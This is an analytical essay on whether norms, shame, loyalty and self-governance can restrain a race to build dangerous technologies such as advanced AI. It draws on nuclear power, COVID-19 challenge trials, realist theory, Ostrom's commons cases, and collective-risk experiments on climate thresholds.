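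AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because it would have harmed others. One possible example is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers didn't run the first COVID-19 challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in ordinary trials. AI Impacts suspects that a company that had ignored medical ethics and run one earlier would have lost much more than it paid in fines.

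This example is weaker than it looks. Law and medical ethics were both obstacles, so it is hard to separate their effects. AI Impacts also doubts that the companies could have captured much of the value of an earlier vaccine. If most of the benefit would have gone to the public, the companies had little temptation to resist, whereas the winner of a technology race may keep far more of the benefit.

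### People inside the project

Norms can also influence the people who do the work. A government or company determined to race still needs willing scientists, engineers and managers. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb project. The Manhattan Project continued without him, as most projects can when one person refuses to take part.

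Speaking out can matter more, because one person may be enough to expose a secret. Suppose ten people know that a laboratory is breaking an agreement, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 65 percent. If fear of disloyalty cuts each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of any report falls to about 10 percent. Norms about whistleblowing could therefore greatly affect verification. The calculation may be too hopeful, though, since the people most likely to object may have already left or never taken the job.

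Respected scientists can have disproportionate influence. Research communities are often small, and AI Impacts argues that governments and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. But this influence can also weaken restraint. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

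### Fears that slow a race and fears that speed it

Fear of retaliation and fear of dying in a shared disaster are both forms of self-interest, so they add nothing to what bargaining and deterrence already offer. Dread of the technology itself goes beyond self-interest, because people may feel horror at a plague weapon even if they expect to be safe from it. But fear of falling behind makes restraint harder.

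The stag hunt above, in which racing against a restrained rival costs 3 in shame, shows how far apart these fears are. The table adds different fears to that game:

| What else each side fears | How sure it must be that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Retaliation, which costs a lone racer 0.5 | 40% |
| The technology itself, which makes any racing cost 0.5 | 25% |
| Falling behind, which makes holding back alone cost 5 | 86% |
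| Both the technology and falling behind | 79% |

Dread works better than an equal fear of retaliation because it makes racing less attractive even when the rival races. If dread reduced the payoff from racing by more than 1, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did. But in the last row, a strong fear of falling behind outweighs a mild dread of the technology. A government that publicizes a rival's progress may therefore speed up a race among people who all think the technology is dangerous.

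Dread can also lead people to reject the wrong things. AI Impacts thinks the Chernobyl disaster was a strong argument for better reactor design, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. It also reports that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, and believes that resistance to nuclear power has caused deaths in some countries. These cases show that dread can hold back a useful technology for decades, but not that people most dread the most dangerous technologies.

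### Loyalty to whom?

Loyalty can lead people to accept sacrifices that a prudent person would refuse, but its effect on a race depends on what they are loyal to. Hume observed that devotion to family and friends makes people generous, yet is "almost as contrary" to large societies as selfishness, because it sets one circle against another. Experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy support him. Participants divided into separate groups became more loyal to their own group and equally mistrustful of the other.

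Loyalty to a nation or firm can therefore increase what Armstrong and colleagues called enmity, the extent to which a team minds a rival's success. It can also cancel the effect of a norm of restraint. If a competitor who races alone loses 3 from foreign colleagues' disapproval but gains 3 from pride and praise at home, the payoff for racing alone returns from 2 to 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

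Loyalty to a profession is more promising, because scientists in rival countries may care about one another's good opinion. But these scientists are also citizens and employees, and theories that explain norms by group identity don't predict which loyalty will win when two of them conflict. When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, most of his colleagues stayed, although they belonged to the same profession.

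Sacred values can also favor racing. Ginges and Atran argue that such values and group identity help explain why people risk their lives in political violence. In a passage in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports that material offers can backfire over Iran's right to nuclear capability too, although that right had no religious meaning at first. Offering money or trade to end a program could harden support for it among people who hold it sacred.

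## The case that norms give way to power and profit

Sceptics about norms can accept that people feel shame, loyalty or horror, but argue that these feelings restrain people only when little is at stake. In a race for a decisive lead, the stakes are high. Refuting the sceptics would require cases where actors continued to hold back even though it meant giving up something they wanted and a breach would have gone unpunished. Otherwise, indifference to the prize or fear of punishment could explain the restraint.

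### Rules that suit the strong

Realism is a school of thought that explains states' behavior by their power and their need for security. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives it from five assumptions. No government stands above states, every state has some means of attacking others, and none can be certain what the others intend. Each wants above all to survive and thinks strategically about how to do so. Mearsheimer concludes that states will fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals, because the strongest state is the safest.

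On this view, the most powerful states write the rules, and states follow the rules that suit them. If a norm lasts only as long as it serves a state's interests, those interests alone explain the state's behavior. Mearsheimer mainly criticizes international institutions, but he says that realists also consider it "a hopeless cause" to teach states to put the community first. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he still describes great-power competition as endemic.

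Mearsheimer's main historical example is the League of Nations, which required states to renounce conquest and to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In the 1920s the League settled a few minor disputes, such as one between Finland and Sweden over the Aaland Islands. He finds that it failed all six serious tests it faced in the 1930s, including Japan's invasion of Manchuria and Italy's attack on Ethiopia.

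Concern for relative power can also undo the effect of shame. A shame penalty of 3 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which joint restraint brings each side 3 and racing alone brings 2. If each state also subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *r* of what its rival gets, joint restraint is worth 3 − 3*r*, while racing alone is still worth 2 because the rival gets nothing. When *r* is above one third, racing alone is worth more than joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. At *r* = 1, joint restraint is worth no more than joint racing, so the two states have nothing to bargain over.

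Governments put a lot of effort into making rules, which is odd if rules matter so little. Mearsheimer argues that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more congenial theory. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, find this hard to reconcile with the prominence of realist ideas in policy debates. Ruggie, another of Mearsheimer's critics, points out that after the Second World War American leaders sought institutions such as the United Nations as well as power, despite the objections of realists. This is evidence that governments believed in institutions, but it doesn't show that institutions restrained anyone.

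A better reply is that realism can explain too much. When a state keeps a norm, a realist can say that doing so was in its interest, and when the state breaks the norm, that its interests had changed. Realism predicts behavior only if researchers identify the state's interests before looking at what it did. Mearsheimer holds his opponents to a similar standard when he says that a strong test of their theory would require states to cooperate despite significant sacrifice and risk. A strong test of a norm would also require that the state had no punishment to fear, which is why scholars still argue about whether a taboo or deterrence explains the non-use of nuclear weapons.

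### Easy promises and small temptations

Most states keep most of their treaties, usually without much enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that this should not reassure us, because states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They compare these states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsal time but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

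In Downs and colleagues' model of a trade treaty, two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a 5 percent cut in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Cold War arms treaties fit this pattern. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, left room for their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues even question how much the Montreal Protocol achieved, because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before countries ratified it, though its members have since gone far beyond those cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more and was violated more. One Japanese cruiser, for example, was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

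The START agreement is one possible exception. It cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent with little provision for enforcement. But the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to know how many warheads the two sides would have kept without a treaty.

The evidence on technologies has the same problem. AI Impacts estimated that the value at stake in its three cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials) was hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. But it could not determine who would have received that value, so the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance.

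The COVID-19 vaccines show how large the difference between a company's profit and the public benefit can be. Pfizer and Moderna each took in tens of billions of dollars, and AI Impacts (2023) estimates that either could probably have made billions more by launching two months earlier. That is a tempting sum, but a company that earned an extra $5 billion from a vaccine worth $1 trillion to the public would have kept only 0.5 percent of the value.

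AI companies may be able to keep a larger share of the profits from their technology than nuclear power companies could. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that profits from AI are much easier to realize, because a company can train and deploy a system within a year and probably break even a few years later. If so, restraining AI will be harder than the record of nuclear power suggests.

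If norms hold only where temptation is weak, they should loosen as profits rise, and this may be happening with American nuclear power. Faster, Please's *The axis of US decline* cites a JPMorgan report that electricity demand from AI data centers is improving the economic case for small reactors. According to C3 News Mag, Constellation Energy made a deal to reopen the plant at Three Mile Island, the site of a partial meltdown in 1979, and sell all its electricity to Microsoft. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that talk of an AI race with China has become a pretext for discarding safety thresholds that survived the Cold War. The timing is consistent with norms giving way to profit, but some people may have changed their minds about nuclear safety or the climate, in which case the norm itself changed and profit didn't simply override it.

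Profit also does not easily explain why neighboring countries treat the same technology so differently. France gets 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), while Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990, after a referendum prompted by the Chernobyl disaster. The value of reactors did not differ that sharply between the two countries, so public attitudes and politics probably explain much of the contrast.

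None of this settles the matter, because the law constrained both Italian power companies and American vaccine makers. A clear counterexample to the sceptics' claim would be a company or government that held back even though it could have kept most of the gain and faced no penalty for taking it.

### Leaving the race to the careless

A norm can make a race more dangerous if only the conscientious follow it. Suppose a careful laboratory would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if it finished first, and a careless one would have a 30 percent chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 17.5 percent. If the careful laboratory withdraws out of conscience, the risk rises to 30 percent. A laboratory can likewise become more dangerous when its most worried scientists resign and leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less.

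How serious this problem is depends on what the norm requires. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race." A laboratory six months ahead can spend that time on safety and still finish first, so a norm that requires only this doesn't make it lose the race. But the lead may be short, especially if everyone is rushing to build one. A laboratory that drops out accepts falling behind, and whoever stays in the race still poses the danger. Carlsmith also worries about unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian governments.

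Dropping out can still reduce the danger if it changes how the others behave. In Armstrong and colleagues' example of five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 60 percent to 50 percent if one team leaves. But the model treats all teams as equally conscientious, so it leaves out the sceptics' concern.

A laboratory that drops out can also give away its safety research. In the example above, the careful laboratory's withdrawal would reduce the overall risk if its research brought the careless laboratory's risk below 17.5 percent. If each laboratory adds its own danger, as with a virus that could escape from either, the withdrawal alone lowers the total risk from 33.5 percent to 30 percent.

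Carlsmith mentions two further motives. A laboratory may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will do it anyway, or it may want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. Prudence alone would not supply either motive, so a laboratory that acted on them would be evidence that norms can lead to real sacrifices. But whether its sacrifice does any good depends on the remaining laboratories. If they also slow down, even though they could take the lead without penalty, the norm has spread beyond the most conscientious. If they speed up instead, the sceptics are right that the norm does not restrain the race.

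### What restraint has cost

A norm may also be strong enough to stop a technology that people would have been better off having. AI Impacts tried to estimate what societies lost by restricting nuclear power and by not running faster challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines:

| Restraint | Estimated cost in money | Estimated cost in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Germany closes half its nuclear plants | $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage | 1,100 a year |
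| New nuclear plants in the US are too expensive to replace coal for a fifth of its electricity | $16 billion a year, plus about $30 billion in climate damage | About 20,000 a year |
| The US gets COVID-19 vaccines two months later | $0.8–1.8 trillion | 90,000–110,000 |

The German figures come from a study by economists, who estimated that the benefits of closing the plants, from avoiding waste and accidents, were only $0.2 billion a year. Most of the deaths in the table's first two rows are from air pollution, which kills many more people than nuclear accidents do but gets less attention.

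The American nuclear estimate depends heavily on what the new reactors would have replaced. If they had replaced natural gas, they would have saved about 2,000 lives a year but reduced direct costs by almost nothing. It is also unclear how much of the cost is due to norms. AI Impacts doesn't know whether activists intended safety regulation to make new plants too expensive or the regulator had no incentive to get them built.

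The vaccine estimate is even less reliable. It assumes that challenge trials could have started in July 2020, when the ordinary large trials did, and taken two months instead of four. But AI Impacts says preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months, so researchers would have had to begin in late 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. A second method, comparing monthly deaths before and after vaccination began, suggests that a two-month gain would have saved only about 20,000 American lives. Another study, described in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimates that such trials could have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

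Some opponents thought the trials would bring no benefit. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2020) argued that with nearly 100,000 new confirmed cases a day worldwide, researchers could test a vaccine without infecting anyone on purpose. Ordinary trials did succeed, but a faster method may still have been possible.

Caution of this kind persists partly because of how people assign blame. An ethics board may become infamous for approving a trial that goes wrong, but it gets little credit for approving one that saves lives, and nobody blames it for deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented. A board with these incentives will tend to be too cautious about harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

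Still, the rules for medical research are less blunt than this suggests. American ethics boards date from a 1974 law that responded to abuses, including experiments that gave hepatitis to disabled children. Boards have since approved dozens of challenge trials for diseases such as malaria and cholera. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls such trials indispensable to developing the malaria vaccine R21/Matrix-M.

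If norms helped to cause losses this large, they can't be powerless against profit, as other sceptics claim. But the law also played a part in these cases, so better evidence would come from a technology with both a dangerous use and a harmless one, and no law against either. A well-aimed norm would lead people to avoid the dangerous use, even against their own interests, while leaving them free to pursue the harmless one.

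### Whether anyone can steer

The sociologist Volker Schmidt doubts that law or ethics can contain advanced AI if its risks are as serious as leading experts say. According to KeAi's summary of his argument, *Taming AI with morals?* (2025), laws may be obsolete by the time they take effect, and effective ones would need a global agreement that rival powers are unlikely to reach. People can already download some AI systems for free and run them on ordinary devices. Moral norms lack reliable enforcement. They also differ between traditions, so people can use them to justify opposite actions, and moralizing may inflame a conflict.

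Schmidt's deeper reason comes from systems theory, which treats modern society as a set of separate systems, each following its own logic. A state is one of these systems and is itself fragmented, so it has much less power to steer society than people assume.

However, fragmentation can also protect restraint, because separate institutions can resist powerful interests without anyone steering society as a whole. Ethics boards could slow vaccine research during a pandemic because they followed their own rules and had no share in the profits. The American drug regulator and Pfizer also resisted political pressure to get a vaccine approved before the 2020 election.

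Those norms had laws behind them, though, and could work despite a few failures. A country that stops most unsafe reactors has prevented most of the harm. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case norms and regulations as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough. It may also be hard to tell whether a data center is training such a system or updating a search engine. Breaches could then realistically go unpunished, and restraint would depend on people choosing not to race even when they could get away with it.

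## Whether people who share a resource can restrain themselves

Hardin thought that herdsmen would ruin a shared pasture unless somebody coerced them. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, checked this against records of real pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Some groups had ruined what they shared, but others had looked after it for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves. Most of these successful groups penalized people who broke the rules rather than relying on goodwill alone.

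### A pasture and two fisheries

In the Swiss mountain village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who do and keeps half the money. Cheating is difficult because all the cows go up the mountain together and someone has to count them straight away to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. The villagers own their gardens and vineyards privately, so they had an alternative to sharing the pasture, which has stayed productive for centuries.

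The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, started from a much worse position. In the early 1970s about 100 of them were competing for the best places to set their nets, sometimes violently. After more than a decade of trial and error, they settled on a lottery. Each September they list the fishing sites, spaced so that one boat's nets don't block the fish from reaching the next, and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best sites. A fisher whose turn has come will arrive early and see anyone who has taken the place. The others will support that fisher because they want the same protection on their own good days. Fishers settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse.

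According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, this agreement isn't legally binding, and fishers enforce it with social penalties and sometimes threats of violence. Nobody seems to have recorded whether the system still exists. Its rules settle who fishes where but don't limit the total catch.

Mawelle, a village in Sri Lanka, shows how a similar system can fail. Its people fished from the beach with nets half a mile long, and there was room to use only two at once, so they too took turns. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute about the order, although there were three murders in the village during his stay. But the villagers had no effective limit on the number of nets.

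Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a share earned 1/160 of the catch. If two sons inherited one share jointly, each got 1/320. If one of them took a share in a new 21st net instead, each son got 1/168. The family nearly doubled its income, while every other share lost about 5 percent of its value. This is the same temptation as Hardin's extra cow, and it arose in a village where everybody respected the rules about turns.

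Twenty to thirty nets would have been enough. A 1933 law capped the number at 32, but officials didn't enforce it. The price of fish then quadrupled, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. A second limit held fairly well until the 1960s, when politicians let two local faction leaders raise the total from 84 to 108. In response, the other villagers held back net 84 and launched net 1, which restarted the cycle before the new nets had a turn. When they tried this again, the two sides fought at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets went out. By 1971 the average net was used only seven times a year.

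Ostrom emphasizes that the fishers knew what the extra nets would do. Most of them wanted a limit, but they couldn't enforce one against rivals with political friends.

### Eight principles and 77 cases

Ostrom proposed eight principles that the long-lasting systems seemed to share. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies and coded 77 cases from them. They counted a case as supporting a principle if it was a success that followed the principle or a failure that didn't. They also split three of the principles in two:

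| Principle | Supporting cases for each contrary case |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 5.3 |
| The limits of the resource are clear | 2.2 |
| Rules about use suit local conditions | 5.0 |
| Benefits are in proportion to contributions | 10.0 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 2.8 |
| Somebody monitors use and the state of the resource | 3.8 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 11.7 |
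| Penalties start small and rise | 2.3 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 3.2 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 2.2 |
| Small groups belong to larger organizations | 2.0 |

The strongest result is that the monitors were users, or answered to users, in 27 of the 29 successes with information on this point, but in only one of the nine failures. Having monitors at all made less difference. In Nepal, villagers who paid their own forest guards supervised them closely, but in another forest there, where the local authorities paid the guards, people had begun to cut too much timber.

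These are correlations, and in some cases the causation may run the other way. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in poor condition. Successful groups may likewise find it easier to pay for monitoring. Some critics think the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, manage with overlapping territories and negotiate access as they go. A study in Zimbabwe found that villagers preferred to spend their time reaching a consensus rather than imposing penalties.

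Ostrom's account of Japanese villages illustrates the case for small penalties. Mounted guards patrolled the common land and demanded cash and sake from occasional offenders, while the worst offenders could face banishment. In the village of Hirano, a guard found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. The village fined them but let them pay by donating to the school. A harsher penalty might have led them to revolt against the rules as a whole, when they had only objected to one date.

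### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

Villages combine gossip, penalties and a long shared history, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. The experiments in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) separated two of these by letting people talk, punish one another, or do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the experiments in more detail.

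Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens a round and divided them between a safe market, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put *X* tokens in the pool, each of those tokens earned 23 − *X*/4 cents. The group's total earnings were highest with 36 tokens in the pool, each earning 14 cents. But anyone who then moved one more token into the pool gained about 8 cents. If all eight cared only about their own earnings, they would put in a total of 64 tokens, each earning 7 cents.

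The results below are shares of the most that a group could gain over leaving everything in the safe market:

| What the players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before each round | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | – | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | – | 85% |
| Talk, and agree on their own fines | – | 93% |

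Game theory predicts that talk will make no difference, because nobody has to keep a promise. Players made their choices in private and learned only the group's total. Yet they broke their agreements in only 5 percent of choices when they had 10 tokens to invest, and in 13 percent when they had 25. When the total was higher than agreed, they scolded the unknown culprit ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this was often enough to get the culprit to keep the agreement again.

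Fines alone achieved much less. Players paid 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from another player, and some players who had been fined seem to have taken blind revenge on others who had done nothing wrong. After subtracting the fees and fines, the groups gained nothing from being able to punish. With one discussion beforehand, they kept 69 percent of the possible gain even after these costs.

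The best results came from groups that designed their own penalties. Four of six groups chose fines, and their members broke the agreement 4 percent of the time. In the two groups that declined, members broke it 42 percent of the time, and the groups earned 56 percent of the maximum. Because the groups made this choice themselves, the four that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines probably don't account for the whole difference.

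Later experiments support the finding about talk more clearly than the finding about penalties. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that talk and informal agreements increased cooperation, but letting people punish one another didn't, with or without talk. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar result from a computer game in which players moved around a screen collecting tokens.

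Whether a group talks or punishes first also matters. In the experiment in *Covenants before the swords*, most groups with unequal members reached agreements when they could talk first, and then rarely needed penalties. Groups that started by punishing were less likely to reach an agreement later. Even the successful groups fell well short of the maximum, because they preferred equal contributions to the most productive ones. The power to punish can also change how its holder treats others. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson had one player send another a wage, and found that senders who could punish offered lower wages and got less cooperation in return. Penalties worked best when they were strong and the punisher had publicly committed to them in advance.

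### When weak rules from outside make things worse

Outside enforcement needs good information. Ostrom illustrates this with two herders who each get 10 if both hold back and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 11 and the other gets −1. An official who always catches overgrazing can stop it with a fine of 2. But if the official is right only 70 percent of the time, some innocent herders are fined and some guilty ones are missed. Overgrazing then raises a herder's expected fine from 0.6 to 1.4. That increase of 0.8 is less than the 1 that overgrazing earns, so both overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than the 0 they would get with no official. For this fine to prevent overgrazing, the official has to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

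Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India made a more damaging version of this mistake when they nationalized forests that villages had managed with considerable restraint. In some countries they hired too few foresters to enforce the new rules and paid them so little that many took bribes. Villagers had lost the right to keep others out, so they had little reason to save trees for later. *From Catastrophe to Recovery* reports that six no-fishing zones declared in Turkey's Gökova Bay in 2010 led to more illegal fishing because nobody enforced them.

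Villagers in these forests may have valued restraint as much as ever but lost the means to protect it. Two experiments from 2000 suggest that weak rules can also change how people think about their choices. Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis asked groups of eight Colombian villagers to decide how much firewood to gather from an imaginary shared forest. Some groups could talk between rounds. Others had a rule limiting everyone to the amount best for the group, but each person had only a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in any round. Villagers under the rule came to choose more selfishly, and they earned less than those who could talk but had no rule.

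Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied parents who were late to collect their children from ten Israeli day-care centres. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting until the fine made lateness look like a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also discuss the possibility that parents had feared some worse consequence and learned from the fine that there wouldn't be one. Either explanation suggests that small penalties can backfire, though a fine large enough to hurt might have worked.

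Formal rules and local norms can also strengthen each other. Alanya's fishers used a national law that gave cooperatives some control over local arrangements, and each year they left a signed copy of their agreement with the mayor and the police. Cox and colleagues report that farmers in New Mexico still share water under agreements reached in local courts more than a century ago. In Gökova Bay, an environmental group began training and hiring local fishers as rangers in 2012. But when Maria Alejandra Velez, James Murphy and Stranlund later combined outside regulation with talk in three regions of Colombia, the two reinforced each other in some places but not in others.

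### How far this carries over to a technology race

A handful of leading laboratories have some of a village's advantages. They know who their rivals are, and their scientists meet, change employers and gossip. But they share Mawelle's weakness, where newcomers did most of the damage. The longer the leaders hold back, the more a newcomer gains by entering. High costs may keep most outsiders out of a race to build the largest AI systems, but a dangerous experiment in biology can be much cheaper. The states that could join a race are also few and easy to name. But while Törbel's villagers can keep a stranger's cows off the mountain, states have no authority to stop another state from starting a project at home.

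Behavior is also harder to see in a race. A fisher who cheats in Alanya takes a particular person's place, and that person finds out the same morning. If a laboratory secretly speeds up, its rivals lose nothing they would notice until it is ahead. Laboratories could hire auditors who answer to all of them, which would follow the best-supported of Ostrom's principles. Their own employees may also reveal what they are doing. Governments would find it much harder to observe each other, because states can classify their projects and imprison people who reveal them.

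Laboratories and states both expect to deal with their rivals for years, but cooperation may break down if everyone can foresee an end to those dealings. The experiments are mildly reassuring because most players kept their promises even though they knew a session would last at most two hours. However, breaking a promise earned them a few cents, whereas a decisive lead in a race could mean the winner never needs the others again.

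The comparison between shared resources and technology races is weakest on the size of the prize. Kaivanto (2018) shows that a lottery for fishing sites enforces itself when the sites yield similar amounts. Suppose one site yields 10 fish and another yields 8, and two boats at the same site split the catch. The fisher who draws the poorer site would get only 5 by intruding on the better one, so has no reason to intrude. If the better site yielded 20, intruding would bring 10, and the lottery would need some other means of enforcement. A race for a decisive lead is like a coast where one site has nearly all the fish. Even in the laboratory, talk worked less well when players had 25 tokens and could take more from the pool.

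Mistakes in a technology race are also harder to survive. The fishers of Alanya had years to find rules that worked, and the guards in Hirano could let an offender off with a fine of a bottle of sake because the forest would recover. Neither approach suits a danger that could destroy everything on the first breach. This applies to both laboratories and states, although both could still use trial and error on smaller risks, such as accidents that do no lasting harm.

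Competitors must also agree that there is a problem. In 1964, a local water agency in California's Mojave Desert declared that users were undeniably taking more groundwater than nature replaced, while a state department denied that this was happening in two of the area's large basins. Users never agreed on the facts or on who should cut back, and years of lawsuits and recall elections produced no limit on pumping. Rivals in a technology race may disagree even more, because they are arguing about a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

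Finally, a government has to leave the group free to make its own rules. Laboratories can't count on this. Competition authorities may treat a pact to slow down as illegal collusion, and a government that wants to win the race may push its laboratories to go faster, much as the Sri Lankan police made sure that the new nets were used. States have no government above them to overrule their agreements, but they also lack the local officials and police who can back a village's agreement.

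## Whether people hold back when a shared catastrophe threatens

Fishers and herders can usually recover from a bad year, so their record is a poor guide to how people behave when a single failure could ruin everyone. Since 2008, experimenters have simulated that danger with money. If the group does too little to prevent a disaster, the players lose most of what they would have taken home.

### Six players and a common fund

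Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students into groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they would probably, possibly or only rarely lose all of it, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version:

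| Chance of loss if the fund falls short | What each player keeps on average if nobody pays | What each keeps if all pay an equal share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10 percent were to be expected, because players did better on average by ignoring the danger. At 50 percent, paying for safety did no better or worse on average. At 90 percent, a player who trusted the others to pay their shares had good reason to pay too, because holding back €2 would have turned a certain €20 into a 10 percent chance of €22. Half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. The players couldn't talk, so each could hope that somebody else would put in the last few euros.

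*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains that a successful group's fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, which may have given some players a reason to pay besides fear of loss. But the advertisement was equally a possible motive at all three levels of risk, so it can't explain why the groups facing the greatest danger did best.

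### A line that everyone can see

Players in Milinski and colleagues' game knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know. They put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten, and each group played a single round. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount, but the pledges weren't binding.

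| What the students knew | Average number of chips bought | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | Eight avoided disaster |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | All ten avoided disaster |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | Disaster certain in nine and 93% likely in the other |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | Disaster certain in seven and at least 80% likely in the rest |

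When the threshold is 150, each student's equal share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine pay their shares, a student who contributes one chip fewer saves €1 but loses €15. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets a €0.05 return, for a total of €0.20 on a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, so the group would do best to buy all 200. But each student does better by not buying the expensive chips, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

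Not knowing the size of the loss makes much less difference. A student who buys nothing saves €6 and gives up €0.75 in returns, for a gain of €5.25. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is bigger than that, so students don't need to know the exact figure. The result might not hold if some of the possible losses were too small to outweigh the gain, so it gives little reason to expect restraint from a rival who suspects that the danger is imaginary.

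The students' promises also became less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged. These groups had proposed higher totals than the others, then bought only about half as much. Many students said afterwards that they had made their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

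### How much uncertainty is too much

The collapse of cooperation need not be gradual. Suppose everybody is buying enough chips to reach the top of the possible range. A student who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost return. If the range is *R* chips wide, that raises the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, at an expected cost of €15/*R*. Paying is therefore an equilibrium only if

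15/*R* ≥ 0.95,

which means that the range can be no more than about 15.8 chips wide.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on either side of that limit:

| Possible thresholds | Result in ten groups | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
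| 145–155 | Four avoided disaster for certain, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None avoided disaster | 55% |
| 135–165 | None avoided disaster | 46% |
| 100–200 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding disaster | 18% |

The sharp drop between the second and third rows is good evidence for the theory, since the students had nearly the same information in both cases. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably describe the same groups.

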